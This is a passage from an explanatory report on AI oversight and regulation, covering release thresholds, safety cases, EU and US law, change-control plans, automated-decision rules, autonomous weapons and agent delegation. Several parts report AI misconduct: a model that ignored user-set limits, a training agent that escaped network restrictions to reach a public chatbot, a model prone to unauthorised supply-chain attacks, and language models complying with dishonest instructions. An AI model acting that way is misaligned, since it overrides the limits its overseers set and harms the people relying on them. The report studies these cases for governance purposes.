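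This refusal concerned propensity, which is what a system tends to do without being told to, whereas the thresholds in the companies' policies mostly concern capability, which is what a system can do when told to. The distinction matters to policy writers because a model can stay below every capability threshold and still ignore the limits its user sets. The fault was also closely related to a trait customers want. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up, and OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was hard to balance persistence with staying within scope.

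Outsiders learned little about how OpenAI reached the decision. Jain said the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the original press report did not say which ones. Without the names, the scores or the pass mark, outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short or whether earlier models passed by a wide margin.

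Governments sometimes test models too. The UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in a simulation. It published this finding on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release began. The institute had access to the model before release, so OpenAI may have known some of the results by then, but the public did not.

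### Approval during training

A release decision cannot prevent harm that a model does during training. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to work offline got through a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring software alerted the company after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later. The alarm worked reasonably well, but the delay after it shows why a rule for training runs has to name someone who can stop the run at once, at any hour, without first finding out what went wrong.

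OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. The pause was voluntary, and the company can end it on its own.

Some researchers want developers to write a safety case before they proceed. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies them to development, including training and fine-tuning, as well as release.

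In a safety case for a training run like the one on 20 September, the developer might claim that the agent cannot reach the internet. The developer would then have to list every route out of the training environment, say what blocks each one, and show that somebody had tried to get through. A reviewer could check the list for name lookups, the kind of gap the agent used, and would have a specific reason to refuse approval if they were missing. A low score on a general test of hacking ability would not have led the reviewer to check for them. But the developer chooses the claims and collects the evidence, so the reliability of a safety case depends on how well the reviewer looks for gaps.

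### What the American statutes add

Some American states have begun to turn parts of these voluntary policies into law. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is broadly similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Neither law requires developers to get an official's approval before releasing a model.

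In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers released models and, in some cases, models used internally that might get around human oversight. Covering internal use is important because the agent of 20 September was not on sale.

California's penalty makes a company's promises more credible, but it also gives the company a reason to promise less, and the fine is small next to the revenue from a successful model. The requirement to report incidents is probably more useful, because it lets a regulator at least compare the reports with what the company told the public.

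### When an update counts as a new system

Approval of a system's first version gives little assurance about later versions. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Schnurr explains that a change is substantial if it was not foreseen or planned in the original assessment and either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. Recital 128, in the Act's preamble, is broader because it includes changes that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system.

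Whoever makes the modification takes on the developer's duties. If the X-ray software was assessed only for adults and the hospital starts using it on children, the hospital could become the legal provider of a new system and have to complete a conformity assessment. Many hospitals would not realise that they had become the provider.

Schnurr's main example is a shop chain that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The personnel department later uses it for internal promotions as well, feeds in attendance records and adds a feature that analyses video. That is likely to be a substantial modification. He then gives cases that are much harder to classify:

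- The chain uses the software for all its vacancies, not only entry-level ones.
- It retrains the software each year on the latest applications, and accuracy shifts a little between demographic groups.
- It changes the scoring weights through the settings that the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one.

In each case the answer depends heavily on what the original assessment anticipated. A developer can therefore reduce its later work by describing the product broadly at the start. This is acceptable if the developer has tested everything the description covers, but an assessor should be suspicious of a long list of foreseen changes with few tests to support it.

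The Commission was still drafting its guidelines on these questions in June 2026. Schnurr proposes that they list changes that do and do not count, as the guidance for medical devices already does. His paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in predictable and fairly light rules. But his proposal would also help a hospital that wants to know when it must stop and ask. Existing EU guidance on product rules limits the burden by not requiring manufacturers to repeat tests on parts that a change does not affect.

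The rule works poorly when several systems depend on one another. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses system A to estimate each patient's risk before surgery. System B uses the estimate when suggesting a dose of anaesthetic, and system C uses it to set the sensitivity of the ward alarms. The maker of A then retrains it on newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. Judged alone, the update is probably not a substantial modification. But some patients whom A used to rate as high-risk may now be rated low-risk, and C will give them looser alarm limits. C may then miss patients who are getting worse, although nobody has changed C. The Act does not make clear who should have checked for this. The hospital should keep a list of which systems use another's output, and refuse an update to A until someone has tested B and C with it.

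### Approving changes in advance

A developer that improves its software every month cannot wait for a full assessment each time, and a regulator would not have the staff to do them all. A pre-approved change plan specifies which later changes need no new approval and how the developer will test each one.

The AI Act allows something like this. For systems that continue to learn after release, a change does not count as a substantial modification if the developer determined it in advance and included it in the original assessment. This wording fits software that adapts by itself better than software that an engineer retrains every quarter, but planned retraining is probably exempt too, because the general definition of a substantial modification excludes changes that the assessment foresaw. However, Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in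 the EU* finds the requirements for learning medical devices unclear when the AI Act and the medical device rules apply together.

The United States has a more detailed procedure. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices there, reviews a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device itself. Its guidance of December 2024 divides the plan into three parts. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test it and deliver the update. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others. A change outside the plan generally needs a new submission if it is significant enough to require one under the usual rules.

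Under the plan, reviewers approve the rules for updates once, before any update exists, rather than approving each update separately. They can give the rules more attention than they could give to a dozen separate updates, but they are approving software that nobody has built yet, so the test thresholds must replace a reviewer's judgement of each update.

### A change plan in numbers

Suppose the X-ray software handles 10,000 films of adult outpatients a month, 1,000 of them abnormal. The current version clears 4,500 of the normal films and wrongly clears 20 of the abnormal ones, a miss rate of 2%. Radiologists read the remaining 5,480. With these invented numbers, a plan for the software might look as follows.

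| Part of the plan | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The developer may retrain the software on new chest films of adults and add two named models of X-ray machine. It may not add children, new diseases or new sources of data. |
| Modification protocol: before release | The developer tests each version on 1,000 abnormal and 4,000 normal films that it never uses for training. The version must miss at most 20 abnormal films and clear at least 1,800 normal ones. |
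| Modification protocol: after release | Radiologists reread 500 randomly chosen cleared films each month. If they find six or more misses, the hospital returns to the previous version within 24 hours. |
| Impact assessment | The developer sets out how each change could cause misses, which patients it would affect, and which other hospital systems use the result. |

If a new version misses 20 of the 1,000 abnormal test films, the developer can be about 95% confident that its true miss rate on such films is below 3%. The estimate is much less precise for small groups. If 200 of the abnormal films come from patients over 80 and the software misses 8 of them, the observed miss rate is 4%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 7%. A developer whose plan commits to equal performance for elderly patients needs far more of their films.

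The limit of 20 should also stay fixed. If the rule allowed each version to be half a percentage point worse than the last, six updates could raise the miss rate from 2% to 5% even though each one passed.

The rollback trigger deals with faults that the test films did not reveal. With the miss rate at 2%, the 500 reread films should contain about two misses, and chance alone will produce six or more in roughly one month out of 40. If an update trebles the miss rate, the software will wrongly clear 60 films a month. The sample should then contain between six and seven misses on average, and the trigger will have about a 64% chance of firing in the first month. If it doesn't fire, the fault will continue for at least another month, with 40 extra missed findings a month.

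The hospital can make this check more reliable by rereading more films. If radiologists reread 1,500 a month and the trigger is 13 misses, false alarms become slightly rarer and the chance of catching the fault in the first month rises to about 96%. But radiologists would then be reading a third of the films that the software was supposed to spare them. One compromise is to reread 1,500 a month for the first two months after each update and 500 a month after that. These figures assume that the radiologists who reread the films never miss anything, so in practice the trigger would be somewhat less sensitive.

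When the numbers reach the trigger, the hospital should return to the previous version without holding a meeting. The people who would attend have already approved the update, told their colleagues about it and perhaps reduced the rota, so they will find reasons to wait for another month's data. If the previous version also fails, or nobody can reinstall it, radiologists should go back to reading every film. The head of radiology should also keep the power to decline an update that meets every threshold, because the FDA or the notified body approved the plan without knowing what else the hospital is changing that month.

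### The French review panels

In France, the human guarantee includes a review by people who did not build the software and do not rely only on its developer's tests. Gruson (2019), in *Ethics and artificial intelligence in healthcare, towards positive regulation*, proposed a "human guarantee panel" of doctors, other health professionals and patient representatives for each hospital or region. The panel would examine past medical records and judge the treatments that the algorithm had recommended or chosen. It would check some cases at random and target others, to notice if a learning system drifted in a bad direction. Gruson also wanted patients and professionals to be able to ask for a second opinion from a human doctor, remotely if necessary.

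A small panel that checks cases at random is unlikely to find a rare error. If it reviews 50 of the films that the X-ray software cleared in a month, it has about a 20% chance of finding at least one missed abnormality at the original miss rate, and slightly less than a 50% chance if that rate triples. The panel would do better to start with patients whose later scans showed a tumour and review their earlier films. It could then learn what kind of tumour the software overlooks, which the monthly count cannot show. Statistical monitoring is better for deciding when to return to an older version, while a panel is better for explaining what went wrong and judging whether patients would accept it.

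There is little information about how hospitals use the panels. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Lancement du premier label européen de conformité en garantie humaine de l'IA* (2023) reported that the Paris public hospital group and Gruson's Ethik-IA had launched a certification scheme, and that eleven pilot projects existed in fields including drug safety and dental health. According to the article, the panels also include suppliers. Suppliers can explain the software to the other members, but they have an interest in the verdict, so they should probably not vote.

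The number of pilots does not show whether any panel ever made a developer change an algorithm. The law also puts little pressure on hospitals. Article 17 of the French bioethics law carries no penalty of its own, and a lawyer told Le Quotidien du Médecin that it does not require doctors to verify that an AI is reliable. Parliament's office for science and technology evaluated the law in June 2026. Its report, *L’évaluation de l’application de la loi n° 2021-1017 du 2 août 2021* (Leseul, Berthet and colleagues, 2026), called for better training and for resources to enforce the existing rules. The summary's section on AI does not mention the panels. This is only weak evidence that they have not spread through French hospitals, because the section is little more than a page long, but a widespread practice would probably appear there.

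### Developers who approve their own systems

Developers judge their own work in much of this process. A developer of hiring software, for example, decides whether the software is high-risk, assesses it, and later decides whether an update is substantial. Frontier developers also write the thresholds for their own models. One objection is that a company that has spent heavily on a model and announced a launch date is poorly placed to decide against launching it.

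One practical argument for self-assessment is that developers know their systems best and outside assessors are scarce. Under the AI Act, the Commission can extend outside assessment to more stand-alone systems, but it must first consider whether notified bodies have enough capacity and how well self-assessment has prevented harm. The shortage is a good reason to choose carefully which systems outsiders examine, but not to let developers make that choice.

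Defenders of self-assessment also point to later checks by authorities. Schnurr notes that authorities can reopen a developer's judgement that its system is not high-risk and order corrections. A company that must write down its reasons, and may have to defend them, will probably take more care. This may be enough for hiring software, because the authority can re-examine the rankings and the company can correct them. It is much less reassuring for a model that can break into other companies' computers, because the correction would come after the break-in.

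The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company that approves its own models can refuse to release one, but it is hard to generalize from one case. The public hears about a refusal when the company announces it, while a model that passed when it should have failed looks like any other until something goes wrong. OpenAI was also still selling GPT-6 Astra, so it lost less by shelving the successor than it would have by withdrawing its only product. Testing by a government institute helps because the company does not control the findings, but the British institute had no power to hold the release.

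Letting a developer approve its own updates is easier to accept when someone else sets the limits and counts the failures. Under the X-ray plan, the developer tests every update itself, but a regulator has already set the pass mark, and the hospital's radiologists learn each month how many abnormal X-rays the software marked as normal. If the developer wrongly convinces itself that a version is good enough, the hospital will probably find out within two or three months. The developer of a frontier model usually sets the pass mark, runs the decisive tests and decides whether to release the model, and outsiders may not even know which tests it used.

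## Deciding which decisions may not be handed to an AI

Legislators have reserved some decisions for people regardless of how well a machine performs, usually because of how those decisions affect the person concerned. For example, a bank may have no right to let credit software refuse a loan by itself, even if the software has passed every test.

### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. Refusing a loan or rejecting a job application normally meets this test, while recommending a film does not.

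An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result. In those cases, a human gets involved only after the decision, and only for people who know they can ask.

The word "solely" leaves a loophole in the rule. One company can calculate a score and another can make the decision, so that neither appears to have automated the decision. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, relied on this when a woman asked how it had scored her after a bank refused her a loan. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

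The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument in December 2023. It held that the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to grant a contract. Otherwise the agency would owe the applicant no explanation, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time.

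The Court set no percentage for "strongly", but an organisation can at least count how often its staff depart from the score. If 500 people apply to the shop chain whose software ranks job applicants, and the manager reads only the top 20 applications, a human chooses the new employee but the software has rejected the other 480. After the SCHUFA judgment, the chain would struggle to argue that the manager made those 480 decisions.

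The hospital's X-ray software may have the same problem. When it clears a film, nobody looks at that patient's lungs again, which could affect the patient as seriously as a refused loan. Because the films are health data, Article 22 also generally requires explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. The hospital therefore needs a legal basis for clearing films automatically as well as an acceptable miss rate.

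In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which full automation is allowed. The new wording would let a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. This would settle an uncertainty for lenders but remove their main reason to keep a person involved. The proposal went to the European Parliament and the Council in a separate bill from the AI amendments that took effect in July 2026.

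Other legislators have reserved particular decisions for humans. In September 2026 California banned employers from firing workers based solely on an AI's decision. A ban on "AI-only" decisions has the weakness SCHUFA tried to exploit, because a company can add a manager who approves whatever the software recommends. The protection for workers therefore depends on what the manager has to do.

France has had a stricter rule for judges since 1978. A court may not base a decision that assesses someone's conduct on automated processing designed to evaluate that person's personality. For most other decisions, the same law prohibits automated processing only when it is the sole basis. A French judge therefore may not rely on a personality score, even if she reviews it and signs the judgment herself. The drawback is that she must ignore the score even when it is more accurate than her own impression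 of the defendant.

### Reserving the decision to use force

Governments have discussed for more than a decade whether only humans should be allowed to make the decision to kill. These talks take place mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one government can block a rule that all the others want.

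The treaty's expert group, which drew up the list of touchpoints in 2018, adopted a new report by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026. The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator.

The legal scholar Aurel Sari calls this formula a mixed success in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with the weapon. That excluded, for example, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The adopted text covers components "operating together". The group's chair said the new wording means the same, but Sari doubts it. In a network of sensors, analysis software and weapons,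 the component that picks out the target may change from one attack to the next, so nobody can list in advance which components make up the autonomous weapon. This makes it harder to place a checkpoint on "the system".

The chair also said, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, that a weapon falls outside the description if the people planning the attack have identified the target themselves, such as a particular enemy formation. If they specify only a class of objects and the system determines which ones to attack, it still counts as autonomous. The decision at issue is therefore the choice of individual targets. A commander who orders a machine to destroy any tank it finds has delegated that choice, even though she chose tanks as the type of target.

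The report requires "control and human judgment" to ensure that an attack complies with the law of armed conflict. Delegates described what this means the following week, at a preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Italy's delegate said that people may exercise judgement and control directly or indirectly. Russia's delegate agreed that human control is important but wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods. Just before the adoption, Turkey had stated its view that the words create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. It also understood the text to permit autonomous functions within limits that a person had authorised earlier.

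On these readings, a commander could satisfy the requirement by setting the area, the hours and the type of target before launch. That is close to the Dutch approach that Amoroso and Tamburrini considered too permissive.

The draft had been more specific. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the group on 1 September, listed four components of human control in the draft's paragraph 36:

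- a responsible chain of command that can assess whether an attack is lawful
- limits on targets, time, space, scale and the number of engagements
- assurance that only a human can change the target or the mission
- the ability to deactivate the weapon

It is unclear how much of this survived. The American delegate praised the adopted paragraphs for explaining control and human judgement, but the Panamanian delegate regretted the loss of practical guidance on how to apply them. The French delegate said that limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters were among the things still missing. This is a serious omission, because a commander's limits offer little control if the weapon can change them after launch.

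The word order may matter too. A draft from earlier in the year had "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. Human Rights Watch had asked the group to attach "human" to both nouns. A government could argue that "control and human judgment" requires only the judgment to be human and lets software supply the control. France's delegate nevertheless took the report to reaffirm that people exercise control.

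Other safeguards were removed in the last days of the talks. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) attributes the changes to states including Russia and the United States. The final text no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Without the reference to design, the text offers little guidance for the early stages, when a developer can still build in the ability to stop and wait.

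### What governments could not agree on

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to ban two kinds of weapons. The first is weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, and the ICRC (2026) urged the expert group to keep a draft paragraph to that effect. The second is autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, which the ICRC (2026) proposed banning in a future treaty. Armed forces could use the remaining systems only against objects that are military by nature. These include tanks but not farmhouses, which become military targets only if soldiers use them, and a machine may not detect when the soldiers leave.

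Campaigners ask for much the same. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of civil society groups, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. Before the treaty's Review Conference in November, Human Rights Watch (2026) joined Stop Killer Robots and Amnesty International in asking for one year of negotiations on a binding protocol.

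The United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. They argue that the law of war already applies to these weapons. Russia adds that such weapons can reduce harm and sees no convincing case for preventive restrictions. Turkey also rejects a binding instrument. India warns against stigmatising new technology and notes that states face different security threats. Supporters of a treaty reply that existing law places duties on states and individuals rather than machines, so it may be unclear who is responsible for an attack that nobody specifically chose.

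Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries voted on 29 October for a UN General Assembly committee's resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. By then, Peru's ambassador had proposed that the parties negotiate for 15 days in each of the next two years and complete a draft protocol by 2028. Seven countries had suggested completing a draft in 2027 instead.

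The Review Conference ended early on 21 November with a weaker result. The expert group will work for another two years on an instrument about applying the law of war to autonomous weapons. In 2028 it is to recommend the instrument's legal form, Anews reports. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop" instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, Anews notes.

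Both reactions are reasonable. The parties now have a common description of the weapons for the first time, and even governments that oppose a treaty have accepted that human judgement is necessary. But their agreement is not binding, and any of them can still block a protocol in 2028. Until then, whether a person has to choose each target depends mostly on national policy. States that want a treaty could move the talks to the General Assembly, where no single country has a veto. But a treaty without the main military powers would not restrict the forces most likely to use these weapons.

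### The arguments, tried on a dismissal

The arguments for and against reserving a decision for humans are easier to judge with an example. Suppose a warehouse company uses software that counts the items each worker picks and recommends dismissing the slowest. Of the 100 dismissals it recommends each year, 90 are justified under the company's rules and 10 are mistakes, for example because a scanner was broken or a worker was recovering from an injury.

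The most obvious reason not to let the software dismiss people by itself is that it makes mistakes, but managers make mistakes too. If managers working without the software would wrongly dismiss 15 people in removing the same 90, five more people lose their jobs when the software is banned. Some philosophers extend this argument from the more accurate machine to war. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) cites Riesen's moral case for autonomous weapons that can "reliably adhere to the laws of war", but objects that Riesen does not explain whose laws he means or how anyone would verify the reliability. The objection is fair against deploying such a weapon today, though it doesn't refute the principle.

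In the warehouse, the software's accuracy is a reason to use it, but not necessarily to let it decide. Suppose a manager meets each worker before the dismissal takes effect. She discovers seven of the ten mistakes, but wrongly spares five of the 90 workers whose dismissal was justified. The company now wrongly dismisses three people, fewer than either the software or the managers did alone. Leaving aside the time they take, the meetings are worthwhile if a wrongful dismissal is at least 0.7 times as bad as wrongly keeping a slow worker, which almost everyone would accept.

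Like any review, the meetings become less useful as the machine improves. If only one recommendation in 100 is wrong, a wrongful dismissal must be about eight times as bad as wrongly keeping a slow worker for the meetings to be worthwhile. Many people would still say it is, since the worker loses a livelihood and the employer only some output. Greater accuracy doesn't weaken one part of the argument from machine error, which is that software repeats its mistakes. A faulty rule affects every warehouse running the software at the same time, while a prejudiced manager affects only one.

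Answerability means that somebody can be asked to give reasons for a decision and be held to them. Air Canada had to answer for what its chatbot said although no employee had chosen the words, so a court can hold a company liable even when no human made the decision. A dismissed worker may want something else, a person who can explain why this happened and who could have decided differently. Software can print a list of factors, but it faces no consequences if the list is wrong. This supports requiring a named manager to give the reasons, though she need not count the items herself.

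The argument from dignity is that nobody should lose a job, or their life, unless another person has considered them as an individual. It would apply even to software that never made a mistake. A worker might still prefer an impartial machine to a supervisor who dislikes him. The company can use the software and meet most of the dignity requirement by holding a meeting where he can speak before the decision takes effect.

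No such meeting is possible in war. Soldiers who fire artillery at a map reference do not consider the people there as individuals either, so an opponent of autonomous weapons has to explain why they are worse than artillery. The best answer is probably that somebody judged the people at the map reference to be lawful targets, whereas an autonomous weapon may kill people about whom nobody made a judgement. This gives some support to the ICRC's separate ban on targeting people, but much less to a ban on machines that shoot down missiles.

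As machines improve, loss of skill becomes a stronger reason to reserve decisions for humans. Managers who have approved the software's recommendations for five years may forget how to judge a worker's performance, and then they cannot recognise the ten mistakes. To prevent this, the company could have managers decide 20 of the 100 cases before they see the software's recommendation, rather than reserve every dismissal for them. That would keep them in practice and show how often their decisions differ from the software's.

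Delay is a strong objection to requiring a human decision when a rocket will land in 20 seconds, but a weak one when waiting a week for a meeting costs a company a week's wages. Anyone who wants an exemption because a decision is urgent should have to show how much time there is, since armies and companies tend to describe ordinary impatience as urgency.

The last objection is that the human merely signs off on the software's decisions. If the manager approves 100 dismissals in an afternoon without meeting anyone, all ten mistakes go through, and the company can say that a person decided. A rule that requires only a human signature does not prevent this. A rule for dismissals should require the manager to meet the worker and hear their case, look at facts the software did not have, and write her own reasons.

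Adewumi and colleagues refuse to name a date after which full autonomy would be acceptable, because some of their arguments do not depend on the current state of the technology. In the warehouse case, the concerns about answerability and dignity would remain even if the software became perfect. But their conclusion concerns systems that develop their own objectives without responsible human oversight. The company set the dismissal software's objective, so the software could fall outside their definition even if it would be wrong to let it make the decision alone.

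### How delegation changes the person who delegates

These arguments take the company's intentions as given. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nils Köbis and colleagues, Nature, 2025) tested whether delegation changes those intentions, in 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the basic task, participants saw the result of a die roll and reported it. They earned more for reporting a higher number, so they could make money by cheating.

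Some participants reported the die rolls themselves. Others had to instruct a machine to report for them in one of three ways. They could write explicit rules, such as "if the die shows 2, report 2". They could choose a set of example reports for the machine to learn from, some honest and some not. Or they could set a dial between maximum accuracy and maximum profit.

| How the participant reported | Share who stayed honest |
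|---|---|
| In person | About 95% |
| Through explicit rules | About 75% |
| By choosing training examples | About half |
| By setting a goal | 12–16% |

The less precisely people had to specify the cheating, the more of them cheated. Participants who turned a dial towards profit could leave the lie to the machine, without having to write a rule such as "if the die shows 2, report 6". The pattern also held when participants could choose whether to delegate. Some of those who turned the dial may not have realised that they were asking for false reports, which makes the pattern harder to interpret. But a manager who tells software to "cut labour costs" may not realise that she is asking it to dismiss injured workers, and they lose their jobs whether or not she intended it.

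The researchers also had people write instructions in ordinary language for human agents and for large language models. People did not always ask the models to cheat more than they asked human agents to, but the models were far more likely to comply. When the instructions were fully dishonest, human agents carried them out in roughly 25 to 40% of cases and the models in roughly 60 to 95%, depending on the model and the task. Warnings reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it, and they worked best when they explicitly prohibited the particular form of cheating.

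The stakes were small, and the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the compliance figures may not apply to current systems. The finding about people will probably hold for longer because it doesn't depend on how capable the AI is. It also adds a reason, missing from the usual list, to reserve decisions for humans. An employee who is told to do something dishonest can refuse, and an organisation that replaces her with software loses that check. A company that does delegate should have a named person approve explicit rules, because a broad goal makes it easier for everyone to avoid noticing what they have asked for.

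### Where software developers draw the line

Software developers already delegate to AI every day, and most want to keep the final say. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, asked developers at Microsoft what they wanted AI to do in their work over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle. They emailed 8,000 people, received 1,193 responses, and kept 448 after removing those that were incomplete, careless or uninformative. These 448 developers described their wishes for 1,535 tasks.

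Three language models sorted each answer by the most autonomy the developer would accept, and two researchers who checked a sample largely agreed with the results. The levels were no AI, AI that makes suggestions, AI whose work needs approval, AI that acts unless the developer vetoes it, and AI that acts alone. In 74% of the answers, the developer refused to go beyond AI whose work needs approval. In another 10%, the developer accepted AI that acts unless vetoed, and in 16%, AI that acts alone.

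The typical developer would let AI produce code, tests and infrastructure work, subject to the developer's approval, but wanted only suggestions for design and planning, and for a group of tasks that includes mentoring and communication. Developers explained that design mistakes are hard to reverse and that mentoring is a relationship between people. These reasons resemble the arguments from machine error and dignity.

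Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work. One said of code review that "marking my approval puts my name on it". But accountability had no clear effect on whether developers would give up the right to approve. Those who identified strongly with a task were more likely to keep that right, and those who found a task demanding were more likely to give it up.

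The effects are modest. A developer with a 26% chance of letting AI proceed without approval would have about a 22% chance if she identified with the task one standard deviation more strongly, and about a 30% chance if she found it one standard deviation more demanding. The pattern is still worrying, because people seem to keep the decisions they enjoy and hand over the ones they find hard, which may be the ones where mistakes are most difficult to notice.

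The study covered developers at only one company, which encourages the use of AI, and those with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply. The developers described what they would accept rather than what they do. The study also cannot show that any of these attitudes causes the others.

The study suggests that a company should not let each developer decide how much autonomy to give an AI. Developers' attitudes, their experience and the type of task together explained only about 7% of the variation in the autonomy they accepted. Adding the remaining differences between individuals raised the figure to 49%. Two people on the same team may therefore treat the same task very differently. One may read every change before it goes out while the other lets the AI release it, and a customer who depends on the software cannot know which of them was on duty. A written rule can require approval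 for the changes that would do the most damage, whoever is working on them.

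## Giving an AI agent limited authority to act

An organisation that lets an AI agent do a task must still decide how much of it the agent may do alone, what money and data it may use, and when it must ask a person. Suppose a company uses an agent to arrange its employees' business trips, supervised by the office manager who used to book them herself. No law requires a person to do this task, but the agent can spend the company's money and send employees' passport details to strangers.

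### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developer designed it to operate without the user's involvement. It distinguishes five levels, each named after the user's role.

| Level | User's role | What the office manager can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plan the trip and make every decision, with the agent's help when she wants it |
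| 2 | Collaborator | Edit the agent's plan, keep some tasks for herself, take over any task at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | State preferences, pause the agent, ask it to change or redo its work |
| 4 | Approver | Choose beforehand which actions need approval, approve or reject those, supply a missing password |
| 5 | Observer | Read the activity log and use an emergency off-switch |

From level 3 upwards, the manager may be unable to do the work herself. If a level 2 agent starts booking a flight to the wrong airport, she can take over and book the right one. She can pause a level 3 agent and ask for a change, but the product may not let her edit the booking. A level 4 agent shows her its plan without asking for her opinion. At level 5 she cannot even correct a date, and using the off-switch may leave several trips half booked.

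The level of autonomy does not have to rise with the agent's capability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult the user before each step, or let a simple one run unattended. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from what they call agency, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator may work alone all day without doing much harm. The company can therefore reduce the risk by involving the manager more or by taking tools away from the agent, and the second method does not depend on her attention.

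The levels describe the user's role but not how well the user performs it. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that users may start approving requests without properly checking them, and that a level 4 agent is about as risky as a level 5 one if all it needs is a simple approval. Their "user" can also be another AI agent, so software could approve everything a level 4 agent does. A law or contract that refers to these levels should specify that the approver is a person.

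They also propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and surroundings. The developer would have to renew the certificate when any of these changed. This would help a company that buys an agent, but the company would still have to decide how much the agent may spend.

### The parts of a grant

The company sets the agent's scope in a grant of authority. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts.

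| Part of the grant | For the travel agent |
|---|---|
| Principal | The company, through the office manager, who signs the grant |
| Agent | One registered installation, with its version number |
| Permitted actions | Search for travel, edit trips in calendars, book flights and hotels for people on the staff list |
| Spending limits | €600 per booking and €6,000 per week |
| Data limits | Passport details only to the airline that sells the ticket; no access to email or payroll |
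| Expiry | Three months after signature |
| Revocation | The manager or her deputy can cancel the grant at any time |
| Further delegation | Hotel bookings only, to one named service |

When a company's AI agent tries to buy a plane ticket, the airline needs to know whether the agent really acts for the company. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to check this by extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, protocols that websites already use to manage logins and access. A manager at the company signs in with an identity provider and registers the agent there. She then signs a delegation token, a digital document that links her identity to the agent's and can state what the agent may do and until when. The airline can verify the token with the provider before it accepts the order.

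The token can also show the other party what the agent is unable to do. In one of South and colleagues' examples, a doctor's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials. The portal gives it a patient's full record, including a specialist's video, but the agent can process only text. It makes a diagnosis without the video, and the doctor overlooks its standard warning that it did not use all the information. If a token had shown the portal this limitation, the portal could have asked a person to review the video.

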